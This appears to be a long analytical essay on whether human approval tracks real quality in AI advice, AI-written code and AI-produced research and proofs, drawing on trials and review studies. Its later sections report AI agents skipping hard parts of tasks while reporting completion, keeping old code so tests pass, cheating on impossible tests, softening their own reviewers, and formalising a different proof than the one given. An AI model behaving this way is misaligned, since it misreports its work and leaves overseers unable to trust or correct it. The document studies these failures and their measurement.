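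The rates are rough. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of the human raters', but on a four-level scale that allows it to call a moderate case severe. Even a low error rate can distort the figures for rare categories. If the classifier wrongly marked just 1 harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe reality distortion, those errors would account for nearly two thirds of the cases it found. It probably misses cases too, since it is a Claude model judging another Claude model's conversations and may find the same flattering interpretation reasonable.

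Few people click the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and those who do probably had an unusually good or bad conversation. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the thumbs data during 2025, especially after May, but this may only mean that different people were clicking. Anthropic says sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. A rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer.

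Anthropic was studying its own product, and outsiders cannot read the conversations. However, two of the four authors work elsewhere, the results are not favorable to the company, and the team has published its prompts so that other companies can run the same analysis on their own users. Figures from a second company would be more useful than another analysis of Claude.

### Whether following the advice helps

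*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with a representative sample of 2,302 British people. Of the participants who had talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about health, careers or relationships, 75% said two weeks later that they had followed its advice. The figure was 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. Following the advice did not improve participants' well-being. This is disappointing, though a few weeks is a short time, and good advice, such as to see a dentist or start saving, may not make anyone happier that soon.

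*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants seldom adopted moral advice from an AI system when its justification was bad. This tendency protects people from careless advice, but it protects them less from a system that developers have trained on approval. Such training can make a system better at justifying wrong answers, as it did for the reading model in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

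There is also evidence that the advice is good. *When AI Gives Advice* reports two studies, with 210 participants in total, in which experts compared AI advice with the top-voted advice on Reddit. The experts ranked the AI advice higher overall and on effectiveness, warmth and willingness to ask again. This seems to conflict with the 51% figure from the Reddit disputes, where the models did badly when judged against the forum's verdict. Both results could hold, since a system may write better general advice than a crowd and still side too often with whoever is asking. The experts also judged only how effective the advice looked, because no one had tried it. They preferred GPT-4o to its successor, GPT-5, on every measure except sycophancy, so experts are not indifferent to GPT-4o's manner.

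Economists can check financial advice without waiting for the client to retire, because they have models of how much a household should save, spend and invest over a lifetime. Taha Choukhmane of MIT compared AI advice with such models, and MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports that people who followed the advice would move closer to the models' optimal choices. The advice was weaker on how to cut spending after a loss of income, rebalance a portfolio and draw down savings in retirement, and a client would have trouble noticing any of these faults. The comparison is only as good as the economic models, and it assumes that people follow the advice.

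### Business advice with a measured result

Like advice about a sister, business advice is hard to judge, even though firms keep accounts, because profits are noisy. The standard deviation of small firms' profits can easily be as large as their average profit, so by the rule of thumb above, a trial would need 1,600 firms in each group to detect a 10% improvement. Comparing each firm with its own past reduces that number, but it is still large.

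*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, reports a trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. Some could consult a business adviser built on GPT-4 over WhatsApp, and the others received a standard business guide. Over about five months, the researchers found no average effect on revenue and profit. But entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well before the trial gained between 15% and 20%, depending on the version of the paper, and those who had been doing badly lost between 8% and 10%.

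With roughly 320 firms in each group, the rule of thumb puts the smallest detectable effect at about 22% of a standard deviation, and splitting the groups into strong and weak firms makes it larger. The losses among weaker firms are therefore plausible but not yet well established. If the losses are real, a company that counted messages would have missed them, because weak and strong entrepreneurs alike kept asking the adviser for help. In an early version of the paper, Otis and colleagues suggested that the weaker entrepreneurs did worse because they brought harder problems to the adviser. People are most likely to ask for help with problems they can't solve alone, and they are also least able to judge the answers to those problems.

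In a study that José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders described in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025, more than 300 managers and executives looked at Nvidia's recent share price and predicted what it would be a month later. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues while the others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone could revise. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts turned out worse than those of the people who had talked to colleagues.

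The study tested forecasts of only one company's share price. If Nvidia's shares had soared during the study, the more optimistic group would have been more accurate, so the difference in accuracy is partly luck. The rise in confidence does not depend on what the market did. The executives felt surer after consulting a system that had no special knowledge of next month's price, which is an example of Christiano's gap between feeling certain and knowing. A manager asked to rate ChatGPT that day would have had good reason to rate it highly, and when the forecast proved wrong a month later, could have blamed the market.

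### Superhuman persuasion and ordinary advice

Little of the advice in these studies is superhuman. Strangers on a forum could see that the writers of the Reddit posts were in the wrong, and executives forecast better after talking to each other than after consulting ChatGPT. Users struggled to judge the advice because they were personally involved and saw only one outcome. A patient outsider would often have judged it better.

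However, AI systems may already be superhuman at persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are stronger evidence than questionnaire answers would be, because people gave something up.

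Persuasion of this kind is not harmful in itself. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that conversations with an AI system durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. But a donation shows only that the argument worked on the listener, not that the cause deserved the money. A system that persuades better than any professional but advises about as well as a competent amateur can get people to accept advice they would question from an equally competent human. The canvassers and debaters also had an announced purpose, whereas someone who asks for advice does not expect a sales pitch and has less reason to be on guard.

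People will probably react the same way to AI advisers that know more than any available expert. They rated supportive replies more highly and trusted them more, and their doubts about AI did not protect them. None of that depended on how much the adviser knew. But the advice will be harder to check, because a forum's verdict, an economist's model or an AI classifier can only expose advice that falls short of what the checker already knows.

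In some fields, results are enough to judge advice that people cannot check. Chess players adopt moves from computer programs that no grandmaster would have found, because the programs win, and a game takes a few hours. Advice on mergers has no such record. Suppose better advice adds 5 percentage points to the value a merger creates, and that value has a standard deviation of 30 points. A trial would need 576 mergers with the advice and 576 without it. Each merger would take years to show its result, and by then the developer would have replaced the model.

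## AI-written code and the limits of human review

Among the common uses of AI, code is the easiest to check. A programmer can run a program and see within seconds what it does, while an adviser on mergers waits years for a result. Programmers also have automated tests, a habit of reading each other's work, and a record of every change to every file. If approval is an unreliable sign of correctness even for code, it is probably less reliable in uses without such checks.

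### What each check can detect

Programmers usually add code to a shared project through a *pull request*, a proposed change that colleagues can read and comment on. If a colleague approves it, someone *merges* it into the project. If it later causes trouble, someone can *revert* (undo) it. In open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, *maintainers* decide what to merge. More and more pull requests come from *agents*, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

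| Check | Can detect | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Wrong results in cases that somebody wrote a test for | Cases nobody thought of, and code that works but is hard to change later |
| Human review | A misunderstood purpose, poor design, visible bugs | Faults that need unusual conditions, and anything the reviewer skims |
| Merge rate | Changes that somebody refused | Whether anybody looked |
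| Revert rate | Faults so obvious and harmful that somebody undid the change | Slow or untraced faults, and faults that somebody repaired with another change |

A sales-tax program that mishandles tax-exempt customers would pass any number of tests on ordinary orders. If the same AI system writes the program and its tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding. Some models also cheat when a task has no honest solution.

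A merged pull request raises the merge rate by the same amount whether the reviewer checked the code carefully and found nothing wrong or never opened the file. The merge rate also depends heavily on who submits the code. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) used 64 features to model whether 40,214 pull requests were merged, and found that attributes of the submitter mattered most, for both people and agents.

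The revert rate is roughly a product of three numbers:

revert rate = d · n · u

Here d is the share of merged changes that are faulty, n is the chance that somebody notices the fault and traces it to the change, and u is the chance that this person undoes the change instead of repairing it. A company sees only the product of d, n and u, not their separate values.

### Developers who thought they were faster

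People can misjudge even the speed of their own AI-assisted work, although they could time it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects on which they had worked for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They predicted that AI would cut their time by 24% and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

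A task that would have taken the developers 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but they estimated 80, so a company that surveyed them would have recorded a productivity gain. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The slowdown could therefore have been tiny, but even at 2% the developers' estimate was off by 22 percentage points.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In the results, published in February (METR 2026), returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (interval 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect. METR believes AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase, because the developers and tasks most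 likely to benefit had dropped out of the sample.

Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them by hand. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI condition. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

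METR is therefore changing the design. It is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI. It is also looking at usage records and questionnaires, though METR (2026) warned in May that people have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately, as the first trial had shown. Once developers like a tool too much to work without it, researchers lose the comparison group they need to measure how well it works.

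### Patches that pass the tests

In a separate study published in March, METR (2026) compared automated tests with human review. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and an automated grader runs tests on each proposed fix, or *patch*. METR had four active maintainers from three of those projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, review 296 patches written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch.

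After METR adjusted for noise in the reviewers' decisions, the maintainers would have merged only about half of the patches that passed the tests. METR measured the noise by mixing in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so METR divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68. An AI model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would therefore score 50%. On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. Without the adjustment, the merge rate was between a third and a half of the pass rate.

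The reasons for rejecting patches ranged from poor style to failing to solve the problem. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the pass rate rose a lot, but so did the number of patches that passed the tests without achieving their core purpose. The next two Claude models did better mainly because their failures shifted towards poor style and then became fewer. If that trend continued, tests would miss fewer outright errors, but the evidence is thin and the newest model in the study dates from 2025.

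Maintainers disagreed with their own projects' earlier decisions about a third of the time, so one rejection is weak evidence that a patch is bad. Much of that disagreement was over finishing touches, since they rated 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to mergeable. The agents got a single attempt and could not respond to comments as a human contributor would. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

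The study shows what human review can add to tests when reviewers take their time. METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if peers rated their reviews highly. Reviewers at most companies have other work to do, and no one grades their reviews.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, more than double the 21.2 of early 2025, and the company was labelling about 90% of them as AI-written.

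Developers chose when to start using AI, so the team compared each person's output before and after adoption with that of colleagues in the same months. This gives a more cautious estimate, that AI increased output 1.46-fold. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the engineers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

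| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. He et al. consider the merge rate essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly.

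After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. They also drew 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. These times are elapsed time, not time reviewers spent reading. Among pull requests on which a person commented, the slowest tenth took more than 63 hours to complete before the surge, more than 114 at its peak and about 73 in 2026. The company caught up by sending fewer changes through human review.

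### Whether quality held

Code quality may not have fallen. Within two weeks of merging an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code base than to open a new feature there, after the team adjusted for how busy they were. If AI-written changes were faulty, they should also have gone through more rounds of revision, but they did not. The automated reviewers, which covered 84% of changes by the end, may have caught much of what people used to catch. The models also improved a great deal between 2024 and 2026.

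Alternatively, reviewers may no longer be separating good changes from bad ones. By the earlier approval formula, the merge rate can stay level while the code gets worse if reviewers also let more faults through. The revert rate can stay level too. As an invented example, suppose that 40 of every 1,000 merged changes used to be faulty, and that people noticed 25 of those and reverted ten. Now 80 are faulty and people notice 40, but they still revert ten because asking an agent for a repair has become quicker than undoing the change. The revert rate is 1% in both cases, but the number of unnoticed faults has risen from 15 to 40.

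At the usage levels of April 2026, AI had multiplied each developer's bug fixes by 2.6 and all pull requests by only 1.8, a possible sign that AI-written code was introducing more faults. But the team had no access to the company's issue tracker, so it could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired new AI-written faults or old ones that people had never found time for. Comparing AI-written changes with others from the same month doesn't settle this either, because both received less review. The team concludes that a sudden collapse in quality is unlikely but that it cannot rule out slower harm.

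Four kinds of data would separate these explanations. The most direct would come from rechecking accepted work, as in the invented example, but blind. Experts would receive a random mixture of changes merged in 2024 and 2026, with dates and labels removed, and count the serious faults. By the earlier rule of thumb for trials, detecting a rise in faulty changes from 2% to 4% takes about 1,200 changes from each year. At an hour per change, this is about 2,400 hours, or less than a week for 100 engineers, so cost is a weak reason for a company of this size not to do it.

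The company could also plant known faults in some pull requests, with safeguards against release, and measure reviewers' false positive rate by counting how many of these requests they approve. About 100 planted faults under each way of reviewing would be enough to detect a drop in the share caught from 60% to 40%. Planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so the change in the share caught matters more than the share itself.

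Third, engineers could trace each production failure back to the change that caused it and record how long the fault had gone unnoticed. Fourth, the company could assign changes at random, some to a person who must read and comment and others to automated review alone, and compare the failures a year later. If quality held because the machines are good reviewers, the two groups would fail equally often. (How good AI critics are at finding faults in code is a separate body of research.)

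### Reviewers' attention elsewhere

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI use, the same share as before agents arrived. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared in an analysis weighted by contributor. The gap remained for the heaviest users of agents, whose colleagues reviewed less than 30% of their pull requests, or about 40% in a fixed set of active projects, compared with around 50% in early 2024. Human comments per thousand lines of code also fell.

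*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests from AI agents in popular open-source projects. Agents also wrote 72% of the review comments. A maintainer can read a change without recording a review, so 61% is an upper limit on the share that nobody read.

Skipping review can be sensible. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, in projects that merge some changes unreviewed, agent changes went unreviewed 69% of the time for tests, 41% for reorganised code and 25% for bug fixes. This looks like maintainers saving their attention for riskier changes. Skipping review of tests is questionable, however, because people rely on tests to check other code.

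The same study also found a lower median time to merge for agents' changes in every month it covered. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found the same on average for all five agents it compared, even though four of them drew more comments than people did. Simpler tasks could explain part of the speed, but that fits less well with the results of *On Autopilot?* (2026), which studied people working with AI. Changes from contributors with little responsibility for the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. When people wrote changes without AI, these contributors waited longer than core members.

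### Faults that appear after the merge

Several teams have tracked merged code through later changes. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for fixes made within 30 days of a merge and used an AI judge, which they had checked against human annotators, to confirm that each fix repaired the merged change. They found such fixes for 3.7% of agents' changes and 2.3% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes, with an interval from 1.10 to 2.39.

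The difference per change is small, but the number of extra fixes grows as a team merges more changes. At these rates, a team that merges 1,000 human changes has about 23 to fix, and the same team merging 2,000 agent changes has about 74. The study's agents date from late 2024 to mid-2025, and newer ones may well do better.

Reviewers could have done little with the signals visible at the merge, which were nearly identical for changes that later needed a fix and changes that did not. The exception was the number of *commits*, the saved steps in which an author builds up a change. Within a project, changes with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of a later fix. The agent that made the faulty change also made the fix in 70% of cases, so the people responsible for a project may never hear about many of its faults.

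Other teams found no loss of quality. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days, and none of the five agents it studied created more maintenance per line of code than people in the same projects. People reverted changes from Codex, OpenAI's agent, about half as often as human ones, and changes from an agent called Devin 1.3 times as often. The other three were indistinguishable from humans. Measuring per line favours wordy code, because an agent that writes 200 lines where a person would write 100 has half the maintenance per line for the same total maintenance. But most of the agents also did well on the raw count of later changes, so wordiness does not fully explain the result. A controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, found no penalty when new developers extended code that others had written with AI help.

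Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, explain part of the disagreement. They followed 854,139 lines of code from 215 projects for at least five months and measured how soon somebody modified them. They repeated the analysis in 88 ways, varying choices that other researchers had made differently, such as whether to count lines or pull requests. Code from agents that people supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code in more analyses than chance would explain. For Devin, which works alone, 15 of 22 analyses found that people modified its code sooner than human code. After the team accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together, only 3 of the 22 did, no more than with shuffled labels.

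Xia and Miller tracked every line added to 182 projects for a year. They found that lines written by AI agents lasted about as long as lines written by people, but that developers changed the agents' lines to fix defects 1.49 times as often. When Rahman and colleagues repeated that design on their own data, the result on defect fixes depended on which program sorted the changes into fixes and other edits.

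Even if researchers settled how long AI-written code survives, its quality would remain uncertain. A line can last because it is correct, because nobody uses it, or because nobody understands it well enough to change it. Someone could distinguish these cases by reading the code carefully, but not from the record of changes.

### Security flaws

Security flaws are hard to notice because a vulnerable program can work normally until someone attacks it. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 Python and Java samples. Code from three AI models of the time was simpler than human code but had more high-risk vulnerabilities. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test by Wessling in which 45% of AI-written samples failed, and newer and larger models did no better. It also cites work by Ji and colleagues, who found that developers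 rate AI-written code as safer than human code despite evidence to the contrary.

Results from ordinary projects are much less alarming. In *The Quiet Contributions* (2026), 98.5% of the pull requests that agents submitted without comment left the number of vulnerabilities in the project unchanged. The two results are compatible, since people who test security probably choose tasks where a vulnerability is possible, and most everyday changes carry little risk of one. The total also stays the same when a change fixes one vulnerability and adds another.

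The same study found that a change's effect on security made no difference to whether people accepted it. The evidence from security-related changes is slightly more favorable to reviewers. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) ran a scanner over 675 of them and found problems in 11% of the accepted changes from the Cursor agent, compared with 20% of the rejected ones and 42% of those still open. But only 12 were open, and a scanner finds only the kinds of flaw it has rules for.

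None of these follow-up periods was as long as the two years that Heartbleed went unnoticed. Researchers would need to follow code from 2025 into 2027 to learn whether agents leave more faults that go unnoticed that long.

### From commits to software that people use

Users might be expected to notice if AI-written software were bad, or good. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The effect of the tools shrank at each step towards a finished product:

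| Output per developer | Multiple after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases, the versions that users can install, by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to human work further down the line, such as reviewing and launching, and estimate how poorly extra code substitutes for it with a number called the elasticity of substitution. They put it at 0.25, where zero would mean that code cannot replace human effort at all. For a single stage with equal weights on code X and human effort H (the weights are an assumption made here for simplicity), output would be

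Y = ( ½·X⁻³ + ½·H⁻³ )^(−1/3)

With code (X) and human effort (H) both at 1, output is 1. Raising X to 2.8 lifts output to 1.24, and even unlimited code could lift it only to 1.26. Raising X to 2.8 and doubling H would lift it to 2.27.

A company that wants more releases has a strong reason to increase its reviewing capacity. It can do this honestly by hiring reviewers or moving programmers to the later stages of development, as Demirer recommends in Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*. It can also have each reviewer approve twice as many changes with half the attention. Both look like a productivity gain in the figures for pull requests and releases.

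Demirer and colleagues also counted new applications in four online stores, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after release has not, and a larger share fail to reach even a modest audience. The new apps may be poor, or people may take time to find them, and the data don't show which. The study measures quality only by downloads and ratings, which have the same weaknesses as the thumbs-up button. It leaves out software that companies sell to other businesses or build for their own use, so it has no figures on customers of firms like the one He and colleagues followed.

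## AI-written research that needs judgement, and proofs that a computer can check

A programmer can run an AI-written program and see what it does. An open-ended research project ends in a written claim, such as that one training method works better than another. The reader has to judge whether the experiments support the claim, whether the researcher ran them properly, and whether the report leaves anything out. Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check every step of a proof if someone writes it in a formal language.

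### Agents that skip the hard parts

In April 2026, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described how AI agents handled difficult projects in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. His account draws mainly on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which he often ran in a system where a planning agent assigns tasks to other agents that work unsupervised for long periods. The agents often left out part of a task and reported that they had finished it. They were most likely to skip the trickier parts, where nobody would notice the gap at a glance.

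In one small research project, he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse" (a model that learns that A is B often fails to infer that B is A) and test some variations. It often skipped substantial parts and didn't mention this in its report. In another case, he asked it to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. It wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. In its summary, the agent described the unused conversion as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility.

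Greenblatt almost never saw an agent volunteer that it might have done a poor job, but agents usually admitted a problem as soon as he asked. He once had agents write a set of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away the answer to one of the steps. When he asked to see some of the data, the agent showed him a neatly formatted sample without comment. When he asked whether there were any issues, it named the flaw immediately. A user who was pleased with the sample would have had no reason to ask about issues.

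He suspects that training taught the models to do this. If the people or programs that grade hard-to-check work penalise a visible failure more than a silent omission, an agent scores higher by skipping the part it might get wrong. He calls the resulting tendency *apparent-success-seeking*, which means trying to make work look successful at the expense of other goals. He thinks it comes from a mix of learned habits rather than a plan to deceive, and labels the idea speculation. Some of this behaviour also comes from lack of ability, since an agent that doesn't understand a requirement will ignore it without comment.

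### Reviewers that believe the write-up

A second AI system can review the first one's work. In Greenblatt's experience, a fresh copy of the model gave a reasonable picture of fairly simple projects if he told it to be critical and to distrust existing descriptions. On harder projects, the reviewer sometimes read the first system's write-up and wrongly concluded that the work was complete. This occasionally happened even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to softer reviews.

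He once had several agents work separately on improving a numerical score, then asked another to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach cheated blatantly, which made its score much better. The merging agent didn't point this out clearly, and he wasted time combining and tuning the result. When he asked about cheating, the agent confirmed it at once.

Reviewers' ratings could be surprisingly unrelated to real progress, partly because agents that cheated accomplished less but looked better. This matters most when someone runs several agents on the same task and keeps the best-rated result. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of cheating, and a cheat always gets the best review. Running eight agents instead of one then raises the chance of ending up with a cheat from 10% to 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. The example assumes a completely gullible reviewer, but it shows how extra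 attempts can make the chosen result less trustworthy. Greenblatt had the impression that he saw more cheating when he used this kind of method.

He also made agents go through a checklist before they could stop, and declare in a fixed sentence that they had completed it. The agents sometimes made this declaration falsely, or claimed to be short of time when they had no deadline. Measures he tailored to specific problems resolved about 80% of one and 50% of another. Designing them required his judgement, so someone who couldn't tell good work from bad could not have done it.

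### One expert's experience and forecast

Greenblatt acknowledges that these are one expert's impressions of two models on unusual tasks. He chooses work that is very difficult or hard to check and pushes the agents to the limit of what they can do alone. Someone who works closely with an agent on ordinary programming would probably see much less of this. Other people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less but was also less competent at loosely specified tasks. He gives few counts, and the failures he remembers may not be typical even of his own projects.

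Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would be almost entirely gone. To allow for progress, his forecast covers tasks that are as hard for the models of 2027 as his were for Opus 4.6. As mentioned earlier, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's predecessor misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra, which is consistent with such an improvement. But he thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist where experts disagree and checking a piece of work is about as hard as doing it. Customers are least likely to notice these failures, so companies have less commercial reason to fix them.

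### Tasks where a claim of success must be false

Companies can give a model an impossible task to measure cheating without having to judge the quality of its work. If no honest program can pass a set of tests, a model that passes them has cheated, and any claim to have completed the task is false. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites two such results that developers published about their own models. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples.

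The two figures show that the behaviour Greenblatt described also occurs in controlled tests. They don't show which model is more honest, because a model can cheat and admit it, or fail the tests without cheating and then claim success. They also don't show how often models cheat or falsely claim success in normal use, where most tasks are possible. According to Greenblatt, Anthropic's Mythos Preview cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks even when the instructions clearly told it not to. Both companies have since released newer models.

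A falling rate of misbehaviour on a fixed set of tests would also be hard to interpret. Greenblatt argues that models misbehave most on tasks near the limit of their abilities, and that limit moves as they improve. Scores can therefore improve while behaviour on the hardest current work does not. Companies also work to improve their results on the measures they have, and he is unsure how far those gains carry over to other tasks.

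### Convincing proofs that were wrong

A mathematical proof can be hard to check, even though it is either valid or not. In 2025, Moran Feldman and Amin Karbasi tested whether GPT-5 could prove simple conjectures that nobody had yet settled, a challenge they called the "Gödel Test". They chose five conjectures in combinatorial optimisation, their own field, and gave the model one or two related papers for each. It produced nearly correct proofs for the three easier ones and failed on one that required it to combine ideas from two papers. Bowkis and colleagues cite the study as an example of compelling but false proofs.

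Mathematical proofs raise the same problem as the reading experiment, in a harder subject. A proof can have the right structure and cite the right theorems but still be wrong because one step doesn't follow. To find that step, a reader must check the proof line by line, and only specialists can do so quickly. In February 2026 a group of leading mathematicians set AI systems ten research-level problems in a challenge called First Proof. Even the companies taking part could not easily tell how well they had done. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether proofs in such specialised areas are correct without expert review. In *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, Howlett (2026) took the outcome as a sign that AI was not about to replace mathematicians.

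Models have improved so quickly since then that these results are a poor guide to what current systems can do. They are a better guide to how much work checking takes, which a stronger model doesn't reduce by itself. A longer and cleverer proof may take even more work to check.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. The writer first states the theorem formally, with an exact definition for every term. Most definitions come from Mathlib, a library maintained by a community of mathematicians and programmers. The writer then supplies the argument, often as short commands such as "simplify this" or "treat the two cases separately". Lean expands these commands into a long chain of elementary logical steps. A small core program, the *kernel*, checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, an axiom or a theorem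 it has already checked. If a step is missing, Lean reports an error.

Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Mathlib, a number n is even if some number r satisfies n = r + r. Given two even numbers, r + r and s + s, the proof has to produce a number that gives their sum when added to itself. It offers r + s, and the kernel confirms that

(r + r) + (s + s) = (r + s) + (r + s)

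A human referee would skip this step, but the kernel checks every step, and it checks page 180 of a proof as closely as page 1. Who wrote the proof and how confident the prose sounds don't affect the result, so a model can't raise its score by writing more persuasively. The false positive rate f in the earlier approval formula falls almost to zero.

That holds only for whether the proof establishes the formal statement. Somebody still has to read the statement itself and confirm that the proof adds no axioms of its own and contains no "sorry", a keyword that makes Lean temporarily accept a gap. Lean can list both the axioms and the gaps automatically.

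Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the person or model writing the formal version forgets "greater than 2", the statement is false, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. A correct Lean proof could then appear to refute the conjecture in a few lines. Some of Lean's conventions also surprise newcomers, such as computing 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers. And if a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, because anything follows from a contradiction.

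A system trained to produce proofs that Lean accepts would be rewarded for choosing a formal statement that is easy to prove, just as a system trained on approval is rewarded for a persuasive argument. People therefore have a reason to write or check the statements themselves. This takes much less work than checking the proofs, since a statement may fill ten lines and its proof hundreds of pages.

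### A checked theorem with an unchecked paper

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a $1 million prize. The claimed result is that smooth flows can break down in a finite time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof, which it described as a formalisation of the paper's results.

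Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that they don't match. In one lemma, the paper claims to control the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of its input. The closest Lean theorem uses m + 5, so it proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean code reach different bounds on a pressure term by different arguments. Like Greenblatt's agents, GPT-6 Astra could point to the problem once the team asked it to look for discrepancies, and it located the first one in under four minutes.

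In a simpler example of this mismatch, the team gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the factorisation equals −1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Lean accepted it, so a reader who saw only that "the proof compiles in Lean" would have wrongly concluded that the written proof was correct.

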